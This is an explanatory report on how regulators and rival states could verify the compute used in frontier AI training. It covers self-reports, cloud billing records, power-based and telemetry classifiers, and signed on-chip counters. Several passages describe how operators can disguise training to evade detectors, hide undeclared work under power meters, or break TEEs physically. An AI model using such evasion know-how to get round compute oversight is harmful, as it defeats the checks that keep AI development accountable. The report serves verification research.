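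Little information is available about the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Publications* from late October to mid-November 2026 include an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, but no new estimate for a single training run. A company's total spending gives only a very loose upper limit for one run. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million, so $10 billion would pay for more than a thousand runs at the EU threshold. Much of the money is also spent on things other than final training runs. Epoch AI found that these runs made up a minority of research and development compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, whose spending became public when they prepared to list their shares. A regulator can use outside estimates to decide whom to question,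 but could rarely use them to prove that a model close to a threshold had exceeded it.

### The case for self-reporting

Self-reporting has advantages for a regulator that deals with a small group of known companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that in the coming years 6 to 35 models will have used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run of the time, with a median of 14 to 16. Some developers have several such models, so there are even fewer companies. The regulator's staff can get to know each company's technical team and notice when an answer conflicts with an earlier one.

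This advantage shrinks if the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI describes a conservative scenario with about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and an aggressive one with about 80, and warns that the full totals are probably higher. For the EU's lower threshold, Erben and colleagues forecast between 25 and about 2,000 models, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. A small office could handle 25 models through personal contact, but not 2,000.

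Another argument for self-reporting is that it adds little work, because compute is so expensive that any large developer already keeps careful accounts of how much it uses and how efficiently. With the hardware-based method, the reported figure also reveals little about the model. External verification is more intrusive, and cloud companies may resist it to protect their clients' confidential information. Ansari similarly concludes from the revoked American order that reporting based on compute was administratively workable, although nobody had tested the accuracy or completeness of the reports against a company that was trying to deceive.

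A declaration has legal value even when nobody can verify it immediately, because it records what the company claimed and when. If documents or witnesses later contradict the claim, the company can't say that it was never asked. The maximum EU fine is €15 million even for a provider with a small turnover, more than the roughly $7 million cost of a run at the threshold. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum rises to €300 million. These fines deter a company only if it expects to be caught, which depends on how likely contradicting evidence is to reach the regulator.

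Employees are the most promising source of such evidence at low cost. A large training run involves people who plan it, reserve the chips, repair the cluster and pay the bills, and some work for the cloud provider. A whistleblower could expose a consistently falsified account or an undeclared run, which can't be done by comparing the developer's own figures. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues describe a programme with secure channels for anonymous reports, and with confidentiality and protection from retaliation for people who give their names. They leave open whether the directive is sufficient or the authorities should add protections specific to AI.

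But whistleblowing depends on chance. Few people in a company may see all the training phases that count towards the total, and an engineer who knows the size of one run may not know that the law requires a report. An allegation also has to be investigated before it proves anything. If nobody comes forward, the regulator can't tell whether the company is honest or its employees are loyal, frightened or uninformed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a wider role, in which protected employees could credibly confirm their employer's claims as well as contradict them.

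These arguments support self-reporting where the threshold serves as a filter for closer scrutiny, as under the EU AI Act. An error of 20% or 30% rarely matters for that purpose. A company there usually gains little by hiding a model that it wants to sell openly, and the regulator can question the company, inspect its documents and fine it. Self-reporting is much weaker where secrecy is valuable, for instance if a law limited the size of training runs and a company could gain a decisive lead by exceeding the limit. It is also weak where participation is voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and Ansari points out that this arrangement provides no way to verify compliance if cooperation breaks down.

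### Why rival states need more

Most of the supports for self-reporting are missing between rival states. One government can't order another to hand over documents, and it has no court that could impose a meaningful fine. An employee who reports a secret training run to a foreign power may be prosecuted for espionage, with no directive to protect them. The state filing the declaration may also control the companies, cloud providers and electricity suppliers whose records would otherwise contradict it. Such a state could produce a consistent false account more easily than any company, and would have more to gain from it if it believed advanced AI would bring a military advantage.

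Even an honest state cannot show that it complies through a declaration alone, because a well-prepared false declaration would look the same. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, verification in an agreement serves to detect violations, deter them and let the parties demonstrate that they comply. Unsupported declarations do little for any of these purposes between governments that expect each other to cheat. More detailed declarations would not necessarily help. The board warns that even basic information about locations and computing capacity can reveal strategic secrets, so a state that isn't cheating may still refuse to give details.

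The board concludes that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight, and that rivals would need hardware and software that can detect attempted tampering. They would also have to inspect the equipment together to gain confidence that neither side had built in a secret way around it. Sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and install widely. In the meantime, the board suggests starting with self-reporting, cryptographic audit trails or both.

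## Checking a declared figure against cloud records and power use

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records of what they rented out and for how long. A regulator could use these records to set a firm upper limit on the compute used in a training run, without relying on the developer's own figure. Electricity meters and other sensors provide further outside evidence, and power readings can often show whether a chip is training. Neither source is yet accurate enough to settle whether a run close to the threshold crossed it.

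### What cloud companies record

Cloud companies already collect most of the relevant data to bill customers, detect fraud and keep their clusters running, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation. The study draws on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies.

| Type of record | Examples | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
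|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment data | Yes | Yes, with false details |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between computers | Yes | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Data on single computers | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some companies do | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
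| The workload itself | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing data are the most useful for checking a declaration, because a customer can't easily use ten thousand chips that don't appear on its bill. The cloud provider also knows the network layout, which shows whether two computers could have worked on the same job, and it measures the data entering and leaving the cluster. None of this requires access to the customer's code or training data.

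### An upper limit from chip-hours

*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term "compute budget" for the most that a customer could have computed with the chips it rented. In the hypothetical run, the bill would show 10,000 H100-class chips for 703 hours, or 7.03 million chip-hours. At full speed, one such chip performs 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour with 16-bit numbers. The customer therefore can't have used more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 5.0 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range for language models, the 16-bit limit falls to 1.5 × 10^25.

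The developer's figure of 9.9 × 10^24 is consistent with this bill if utilisation was just under 40%. A declared figure of 4 × 10^24 would imply only 16%, and the regulator could ask what else the chips were doing. The developer might legitimately answer that they ran failed experiments or served a chatbot, since neither counts towards the EU total. The compute budget covers everything the customer did on the cluster, so it can't show how large any single run was.

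A cloud bill is most conclusive for smaller customers. Even at full speed, a customer needs at least 2.8 million H100-hours to reach the EU threshold with 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 million with 8-bit numbers. A regulator could rule out anyone billed for less than 1.4 million hours from the bill alone, provided that it covers all the compute that counts towards the model.

For larger customers, the bill is mainly useful to the regulator for deciding whom to question. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the peak speed the European Commission uses for the H100, the same run takes about 38,000. Very few customers rent even 38,000 chips.

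The cloud company can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips were, instead of assuming a utilisation rate. Traffic between computers, and to and from each chip's memory, also indicates how much the chips computed. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, even these measurements only give an upper limit, because some operations may have served another purpose.

### Where cloud records fall short

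If the developer owns the data centre, the records are no longer independent, and a regulator that asks the company for chip-hours gets another self-report. Erben and colleagues note that cloud data are less valuable when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or the same company. They also mention that Meta announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s, enough for 35 clusters of the hypothetical size.

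The electricity supplier can still provide outside evidence about a developer's own data centre. EU rules also require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. The hypothetical cluster would draw up to 14 megawatts, well above that threshold. But the operator writes that report too, and an annual total for a whole site is little help in checking one month of training.

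Ansari notes that each cloud company's records cover only its own machines. If the hypothetical developer had rented half its chips from each of two companies, each would have recorded 3.5 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. A regulator could add the two figures together if it had both records. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends a standard report for all cloud companies. It also recommends that they report how many operations per second a customer could perform, because a customer that rents a very large cluster for a short time may have a modest total.

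Some of the compute that counts under EU rules may not appear on the developer's bills. If the developer started from another company's model, that company's cloud provider or own data centre holds the records of the original training.

The regulator also needs legal access to the records. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would need help from other governments or would have to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This could help an honest developer whose declaration looks suspiciously low, but a dishonest one could decline, and the Commission could conclude little from its refusal.

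### Telling training from other work

The upper limit would be much more useful if the regulator knew how much of the chip time went into training. Workload classification means trying to determine what kind of job a chip is running without looking at the code or data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level for weeks. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns but exchange little with the internet. A chatbot service answers requests from outside, so its workload changes as requests arrive and finish. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can use these differences in power, memory use and network traffic to distinguish training from serving users.

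The 95% accuracy often cited in discussions of workload classification is for telling different neural networks apart, although Ansari describes it as the accuracy achieved in identifying AI training. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used data described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The dataset contains 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster with V100 chips. The labels cover 26 classes of network from ten families, and the readings include chip utilisation, memory use, temperature and power.

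All the labelled jobs in that collection were AI training jobs, so the classifier had to distinguish between types of training, such as training an image model or a language model, but not between training and inference or scientific computing. The 95% figure may also be somewhat too high. Many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the data by chip, so readings from the same job could be in both the training set and the test set.

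*Governing Through the Cloud* adds that real data centres have more varied software and hardware than such experiments. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if every false alarm led to a report to the regulator. It suggests that cloud companies should ask customers to declare large workloads, then check these declarations with a classifier and investigate doubtful cases.

The research also assumed that nobody was trying to hide anything. In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, covering training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Using nine standard readings from each chip, taken once a second, their classifier separated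 training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds the classifier hadn't seen before.

The classifier also mistook 3.1% of the other jobs for training. At that rate, a cloud company with 10,000 ordinary jobs would have about 300 false alarms. The company could reduce them by checking only customers with very large clusters, or by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, at the risk of missing more training.

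The readings come from the chip through software, so their reliability depends on who controls the machine. A cloud company controls the underlying system and can check on a tenant, but a developer that owns the hardware could send the regulator false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that chips in a developer's own data centre would have special protection against tampering.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this dependence on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models the classifier hadn't seen. The clearest sign of training was a distinctive dip in the current when the chip updated the model's weights, a step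 that mainly moves data in and out of memory. When they disguised the training, detection stayed at 99% or more in three of four tests. In the other, it fell to between 48% and 88%, but an additional rule raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to record the work that the operator had declared, such as inference, and flagged anything that looked different. He gave the detector no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

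The result depends on the quality of the reference recording. If the recording leaves out a type of work that the operator declared, the detector raises alarms almost constantly whenever that work runs, which alerts the verifier to the mistake. But a corrupt recording can cause the detector to miss hidden training, so the verifier would have to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson also tested only one chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

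A meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler to install than a probe for each of the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the fact that chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations, a meter that took two or more readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way.

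These results come entirely from simulated data. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm, and nobody has yet shown how often this would happen in a real data centre. The method adds little to what a cloud company can already see, but it would be more useful to a regulator or foreign inspector who can't trust anything inside the building.

### Estimating operations from power

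A compute threshold requires a number of operations as well as evidence of training. Power is an obvious place to look for it, because every operation uses energy. In simplified form:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power draw, F the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation, and P₀ the power used for everything else, such as cooling and idle equipment. If r and P₀ were fixed, a verifier could subtract P₀ from each power reading, divide by r, and add up the results over the run to get the total number of operations.

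But r varies a great deal with the numerical precision, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and the voltage, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They cite measurements for an older generation of chip technology in which arithmetic and access to on-chip memory used between 0.03 and 100 picojoules per operation, a range of more than three thousandfold. A large training job repeats the same kinds of operation, so its average varies much less, but an outside meter can't show where in the range that average lies.

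An experiment in 2026 tested how well the approach works on data-centre chips. The researcher connected two V100s and ran a script that imitated the training of a language model. The estimator could see the power draw, the activity of the chips' memory and the traffic between the chips, but not the code. Its first version used a linear formula:

C ≈ (E − a × M − b × N − p × t) / e

C is the estimated number of operations. E is the energy used above the idle level, M is the amount of data moved to and from memory, N is the amount moved between the two chips, and t is the duration. The other four letters are constants that convert these quantities into energy; e is the energy per operation. The researcher set the constants using training jobs with known operation counts.

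The true counts came from a tool in PyTorch, a neural network library. The tool calculates the number of operations from the sizes of the tables of numbers that the program multiplies. For example, multiplying an m by k table by a k by n table takes about 2 × m × k × n operations. The researcher ran 88 configurations ten times each, varying the model's size and shape, the length of the texts and the number of texts processed at once. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher used two thirds of the configurations to set the constants and the rest to test the estimates.

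| Estimator | Signals | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Power, memory activity, traffic between chips | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | All three | 10.4% |

The linear version gave better results with power alone than with all three signals. If this also held in a large cluster, a verifier could install only power meters, without monitoring memory or the connections between chips. The experiment doesn't settle whether power data is enough, because the most accurate estimator, the neural network, used all three signals.

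A median error of 10.4% for honest workloads is quite good, well within the 30% that the Commission allows developers and smaller than the typical disagreement between the two methods developers use. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the estimate for the worst configuration was 41% below the true figure.

An under-reading of 41% makes a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be one of 10^25, the EU threshold. To be sure of catching every run above that threshold, a regulator would have to investigate any reading above about 5.9 × 10^24, including those from many honest developers whose models were well below the threshold. The same error would give a reading of 5.9 × 10^25 for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is still far above the EU threshold but below California's.

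The V100 is several generations old, and results from two of them are weak evidence about a cluster of thousands, with its cooling systems, failures and mixture of jobs. The models were small and trained on random data, always with 16-bit numbers. The researcher set the constants and tested the estimator on the same machine. The researcher also designed both the estimator and the workloads meant to defeat it, so an independent team might well find larger errors. Results from one machine are also a poor guide to another, since the average error was only 4.5% in an earlier version of the experiment on a small single-board computer.

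The power readings also came from sensors on the chips' boards, through the operator's software. A verifier that doesn't trust the operator would need its own meter and would have to repeat the calibration with it. A meter also measures the power used by every operation the chips perform, including recomputing activations. Developers may leave those recomputations out of the EU total, so an estimate based on a perfect reading could still differ from a correct declaration.

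Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared work an operator could add before the total energy looked too high for the declared work. From measurements of A100 chips, they found that the hidden work could amount to at least 0.41 of the operations the machine could perform at full speed in the declared number format, and they could not rule out a share as high as 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

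If the A100 results applied to the hypothetical cluster, 41% of its capacity over the 29 days would be about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a second training run as large as the declared one. The share that could actually be hidden would depend on the type of chip and how busy the declared work kept it, but a power meter alone could miss a large hidden run.

Giving the verifier more access reduces this room considerably. Under the tightest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, which include letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same chip settings, the share falls to 0.059, which would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the hypothetical cluster. The calculation still assumes that the operator performed the declared work, which a power meter can't confirm.

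## Counting operations on the chip and signing the count

A chip can count its own work far more accurately than an outsider can infer it from power use. Data-centre accelerators already contain suitable counters, but the machine's owner also controls the software that reads them. On-chip metering would take the count out of the owner's control. Circuits on the chip would record the operations, protected software would read the total, and a key inside the chip would sign it. A verifier would then combine the signed reports from all the chips in the cluster.

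### From the arithmetic units to a counter

Nearly all the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which modern Nvidia chips do in special circuits called tensor cores. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by Nvidia engineers, estimate a chip's utilisation from two readings it already provides:

U ≈ A × f / f_max

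A is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy, f is the chip's clock speed, and f_max is the highest speed at which the tensor cores can run, 1,830 megahertz on an H100. If the tensor cores are busy in half of all cycles and the clock averages 1,464 megahertz, utilisation is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. This gives the hardware-based formula a value of U that doesn't depend on the model's architecture.

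Pedersen and colleagues tested the method on multiplications of known size. On H100s, at least 99% of the estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true utilisation, after a correction for padding. (Chips process tables in blocks of fixed size, fill incomplete blocks with zeros and multiply the zeros too. For large tables, this adds 2–5% on average.) In the hypothetical run, an error of 2 percentage points would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the total.

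Across 608 real training jobs on H100s, utilisation averaged about 25%, and the counters differed from the developers' own software by an average of 6.2 percentage points. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average difference was below 5 points. The largest disagreements came from errors in the developers' software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation when the counters showed 26%, because the software's formula didn't fit the model's unusual design and overstated the operations about threefold. With the formula corrected, the software reported 18%. An honest developer that uses a standard tool on a new design can therefore badly miscalculate its compute, and checking against the counters would reveal the mistake.

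These counters have two shortcomings as a legal meter. They show how busy the tensor cores were but not which number format the cores used, and the operation count depends on both. They also average over 30 seconds at most, so someone would have to collect about 84,000 readings from each chip during the hypothetical run, and any gap could hide work. A purpose-built meter would keep a running total for each number format.

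### Firmware, keys and signed reports

Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warns that current GPUs provide little trusted data about their own use, and that a well-resourced owner can modify them. The study uses timing and memory measurements to look for signs of activity without relying on the manufacturer's counters. These signs can indicate that a chip is working, but not how many operations it has performed.

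Protecting the count starts with a root of trust, the one component that the verifier has to accept without further checks. According to Ansari, the H100's root of trust consists of secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, carries the manufacturer's signature. The chip won't load firmware that fails this check, so the owner can't simply install a version that reports a lower count.

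The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it is running. The verifier checks the signature against a list of genuine chips and compares the software's hash with that of the version it has approved. To turn an attestation into a meter reading, the firmware would add the operation count, the period it covers, and a random number that the verifier had just sent. The random number stops the operator from resubmitting an old report. In the hypothetical run, each chip's signed count would be about 1.0 × 10^21 operations.

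Existing products attest less than this. Most rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the most widely available TEEs are on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that direct the accelerators, and training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protected area to the accelerator.

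*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on the generation after the H100. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts. The system also encrypts the connection between the CPU and the GPUs and the links among the GPUs. A remote party receives two signed reports, one on the software the virtual machine loaded at launch and one from the GPU. The GPU releases its session encryption keys only after both reports pass the check.

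Support for several linked GPUs is new. As late as April 2026, Ansari gave its absence as the main reason TEEs couldn't attest a large training run. Even now, with eight GPUs in each system, the hypothetical cluster would consist of 1,250 systems, and somebody would have to link their reports.

The reports prove that genuine hardware started with particular software. They don't show how many operations the GPUs performed, what data the software loaded later or which model resulted. A developer could include a program that reads the counters and signs the totals, but the verifier would have to examine that program first. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of their study of hardware guarantees that a TEE also doesn't stop the developer from training on other machines with the protection switched off.

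### Three designs for a meter

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter that an owner can't easily falsify. The cheapest uses the performance counters already on the chip. An H100 counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, and new firmware could sign these counts. But engineers designed the counters to find faults and tune performance, and firmware interfaces give access to them. Ansari considers this design the weakest against an owner determined to cheat.

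A second design spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Petrie (2025) developed it in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, mainly to lock stolen or misused chips. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as routing data, and holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on. To get an allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to an authority such as a regulator. The authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature, increases its allowance, and then subtracts one for every operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops letting operations through.

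A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The security comes from the number of blocks, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. The blocks also contain no secret worth stealing, since they need only the authority's public key to check a licence.

The blocks limit a chip's use better than they measure it. A regulator could add up the licences it had issued to find the most a chip could have done, but any unused allowance disappears when the chip is switched off, so the total may be too high. A block that routes data counts packets, which someone would have to convert into arithmetic operations. Petrie mentions a signed log of the work the blocks have allowed, but only as a possible extension.

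The most ambitious design is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It puts a small, separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne recommend a version with an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The interlock encrypts everything that leaves, so only approved devices can read it. The guarantee processor can then observe all the traffic and apply rules to it, without anyone having to trust the accelerator's internal design.

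Traffic doesn't show how much arithmetic the accelerator has done, so FlexHEG still needs a local operation count. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking it from the performance counters, the instructions sent to the accelerator, or power use. Using the performance counters requires some of the trust in the manufacturer that the interlock was meant to remove, and power-based estimates have large errors. The guarantee processor could also have the accelerator report each operation, then repeat a small random share to check the reports. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power for this.

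The amount of work encryption takes depends on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between an H100 and the wider network would take work equal to about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the faster links to neighbouring chips would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory about 11%. The quickest interlock to build would replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. This card doesn't handle traffic among the chips inside the server, so the enclosure would probably have to surround all of those chips.

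Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Ansari proposes using existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states.

### Adding up a cluster without counting twice

A verifier can measure a cluster's total work by adding up the signed counts of all its chips. The compute behind one model is harder to determine, because chips pass results back and forth throughout training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the FlexHEG study, proposes that every intermediate result carry a "receipt" for the computation that produced it. The verifier could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from.

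A receipt with a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and returns the result with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
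2. The interlock creates a new session number for the accelerator and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its full log, which lists every session that has contributed so far and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For a session already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

In the example, chip B returns a log with 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. Chip A has already logged its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

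Each entry takes about 28 bytes. The log for the hypothetical cluster would be about 280 kilobytes, and a log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. When the finished weights leave the cluster, they carry a signed certificate with the detailed log. If a later project combines them with other weights, the verifier can see which sessions appear in both logs and count them once.

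A chip may keep computing while it sends a long result, so the log at the start of the message could be out of date by the end. The interlock therefore adds a margin for the work still to come and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds that margin. The resulting error stays the same size as data moves around the cluster, because each receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

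Data from outside the cluster may contain the results of earlier computation but arrive without a log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect such data and sign its hash, or that the interlock accept it only after a long delay. If the hardware limited each run to 10^26 FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, a developer would need ten successive runs to reach 10^27, and the delays alone would add more than two years. The delay would help enforce such a limit, but a regulator still wouldn't know how much compute had gone into the outside data. If a law depended on total compute, somebody would have to inspect the data.

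### Why a perfect count isn't the legal figure

Compute thresholds depend on what the operations were for, which a counter doesn't record. The EU total, for example, can leave out recomputed activations. If the hypothetical developer recomputed all of them during the backward pass, the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A perfect counter would show 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold, but the correct legal figure would still be 9.9 × 10^24. The count would also include padding, evaluations and failed experiments.

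A counter also cannot divide its total among models. If two models take turns on the same chips, the signed reports give only their combined compute. FlexHEG's log is more informative, but it records everything that could have influenced a result, so it counts the first model's operations toward the second unless the operator restarts the chips between projects. An honest developer would therefore have a good reason to restart them.

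The count can also be too low, because it leaves out any relevant work done on other clusters. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their log may miss work that never led to a message, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. If one chip generates 100 samples and sends the best 10, its count covers all 100. If 100 chips generate one sample each and only 10 of them send anything, the log omits the work of the other 90, which would count under the EU's rule on discarded samples.

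Like a cloud bill, the signed total is most useful as an upper limit on the work done on the metered chips. If the total exceeds the threshold, the developer has to show which of the counted operations the law excludes. In the example, the developer would have to account for 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of recomputation, and the regulator would need reliable evidence of what the chips were running to check that claim.

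### Binding the count to code, data and weights

The developer could supply this evidence by including hashes of the code, settings, data and weights in the same signed record as the count. The code hash identifies the program that the auditor should examine to see whether recomputation was switched on. The hash of the starting weights should match the hash of the final weights in an earlier record, so that the auditor can follow a model through every stage of training. The last hash in this chain should match the model that the developer released. Without these links, a developer could present a genuine count from a small run as the count for a larger model.

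Several projects in 2026 have worked on such records, mostly to protect companies that use other people's models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a signed set of training claims bound to the hash of the finished model. The claims cover the data, code, software environment, main training settings, accelerator type, start and end times, and output hashes. They don't include an operation count, although there is no obvious reason the developer couldn't add one. The proposal is a position paper and reports no experimental results.

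*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype. The developer uploads its data, a starting model and settings to a training platform, which runs an approved program, records the conditions, hashes all the files and signs the result. In tests, the prototype reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and hardly slowed training.

The prototype has no hardware root of trust, so the verifier has to trust whoever operates the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. They had to prevent developers from running their own code, because that code could falsify the record. Leading AI companies write much of their own training software, so they would probably not accept this restriction. The platform currently supports only simple prediction tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning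 library.

Hardware protection could give developers more freedom. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, which uses a TEE on Intel processors to record training steps in a permanent log, and AICert, which ties the settings, data hashes and final weights to measurements made when the computer starts. AICert works only for fine-tuning in a prepared software package. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to generative models that run across CPUs and GPUs. It uses a hash that a program can update as each item of data arrives, which suits datasets too large to process at once.

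Even in a complete record, a dataset's hash identifies the dataset but doesn't show whether people or another model wrote the text. If the training ran on an accelerator outside the TEE, the verifier also needs evidence that the accelerator did the declared work. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer commits to intermediate results during training, and a TEE then recomputes selected parts.

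### Who holds the keys

On Nvidia's chips, the signatures trace back to keys that Nvidia controls. A European regulator checking an American developer may accept this, since the developer can't issue its own chip certificates. But the regulator depends on Nvidia to keep the keys safe and to certify only genuine chips. It also has to trust the firmware, because anyone who can sign an update can change what the chip reports.

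A rival state would have much less reason to trust the arrangement. If China used American accelerators, it might suspect that their firmware could spy on its work or switch off the chips. If it used its own accelerators, the United States might suspect that their counters gave false readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of security, AI and policy researchers, also lists the leakage of trade secrets as an unsolved problem.

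Petrie and Aarne try to avoid dependence on one manufacturer or government. They would publish the guarantee processor's design so that each side could examine it and check randomly selected chips against it. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result. Firmware updates would need signatures from a set number of parties. If four of five had to sign, for example, no single government could force an update or block one. Each party that had observed the manufacturing could publish its own list of genuine device keys for outsiders to compare.

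### Physical attacks

An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false counts. Ansari describes repeated security failures in Intel's SGX, an early TEE, as a warning that such environments are hard to secure. *PAL*M* cites TEE.fail, a published attack in which researchers broke modern TEEs through physical access to the machine.

Such attacks don't necessarily contradict what the manufacturers promise. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that its confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Confidential computing mainly protects customers who rent a machine against other software running on it, including the cloud company's own. In a compute audit, the prover may own the building, employ the technicians and have months alone with the chips. A TEE that is good enough for cloud customers may therefore be inadequate for an audit,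 especially when the prover is a state.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security is especially difficult when the same chip runs the workload and checks it. Stronger protection can delay the chip or require changes to its supply chain, which conflicts with the manufacturer's commercial interests. One hardware security expert interviewed for the study said researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Other experts still thought a separate security area would improve on current chips.

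FlexHEG's enclosure would add another layer of protection. One version would show inspectors that somebody had opened it, while a stronger version would detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator. Small enclosures of the stronger kind already protect processors that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four such devices on sale with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, none of which is publicly known to have been broken. They still think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures. An enclosure for accelerators would also have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip and allow repairs.

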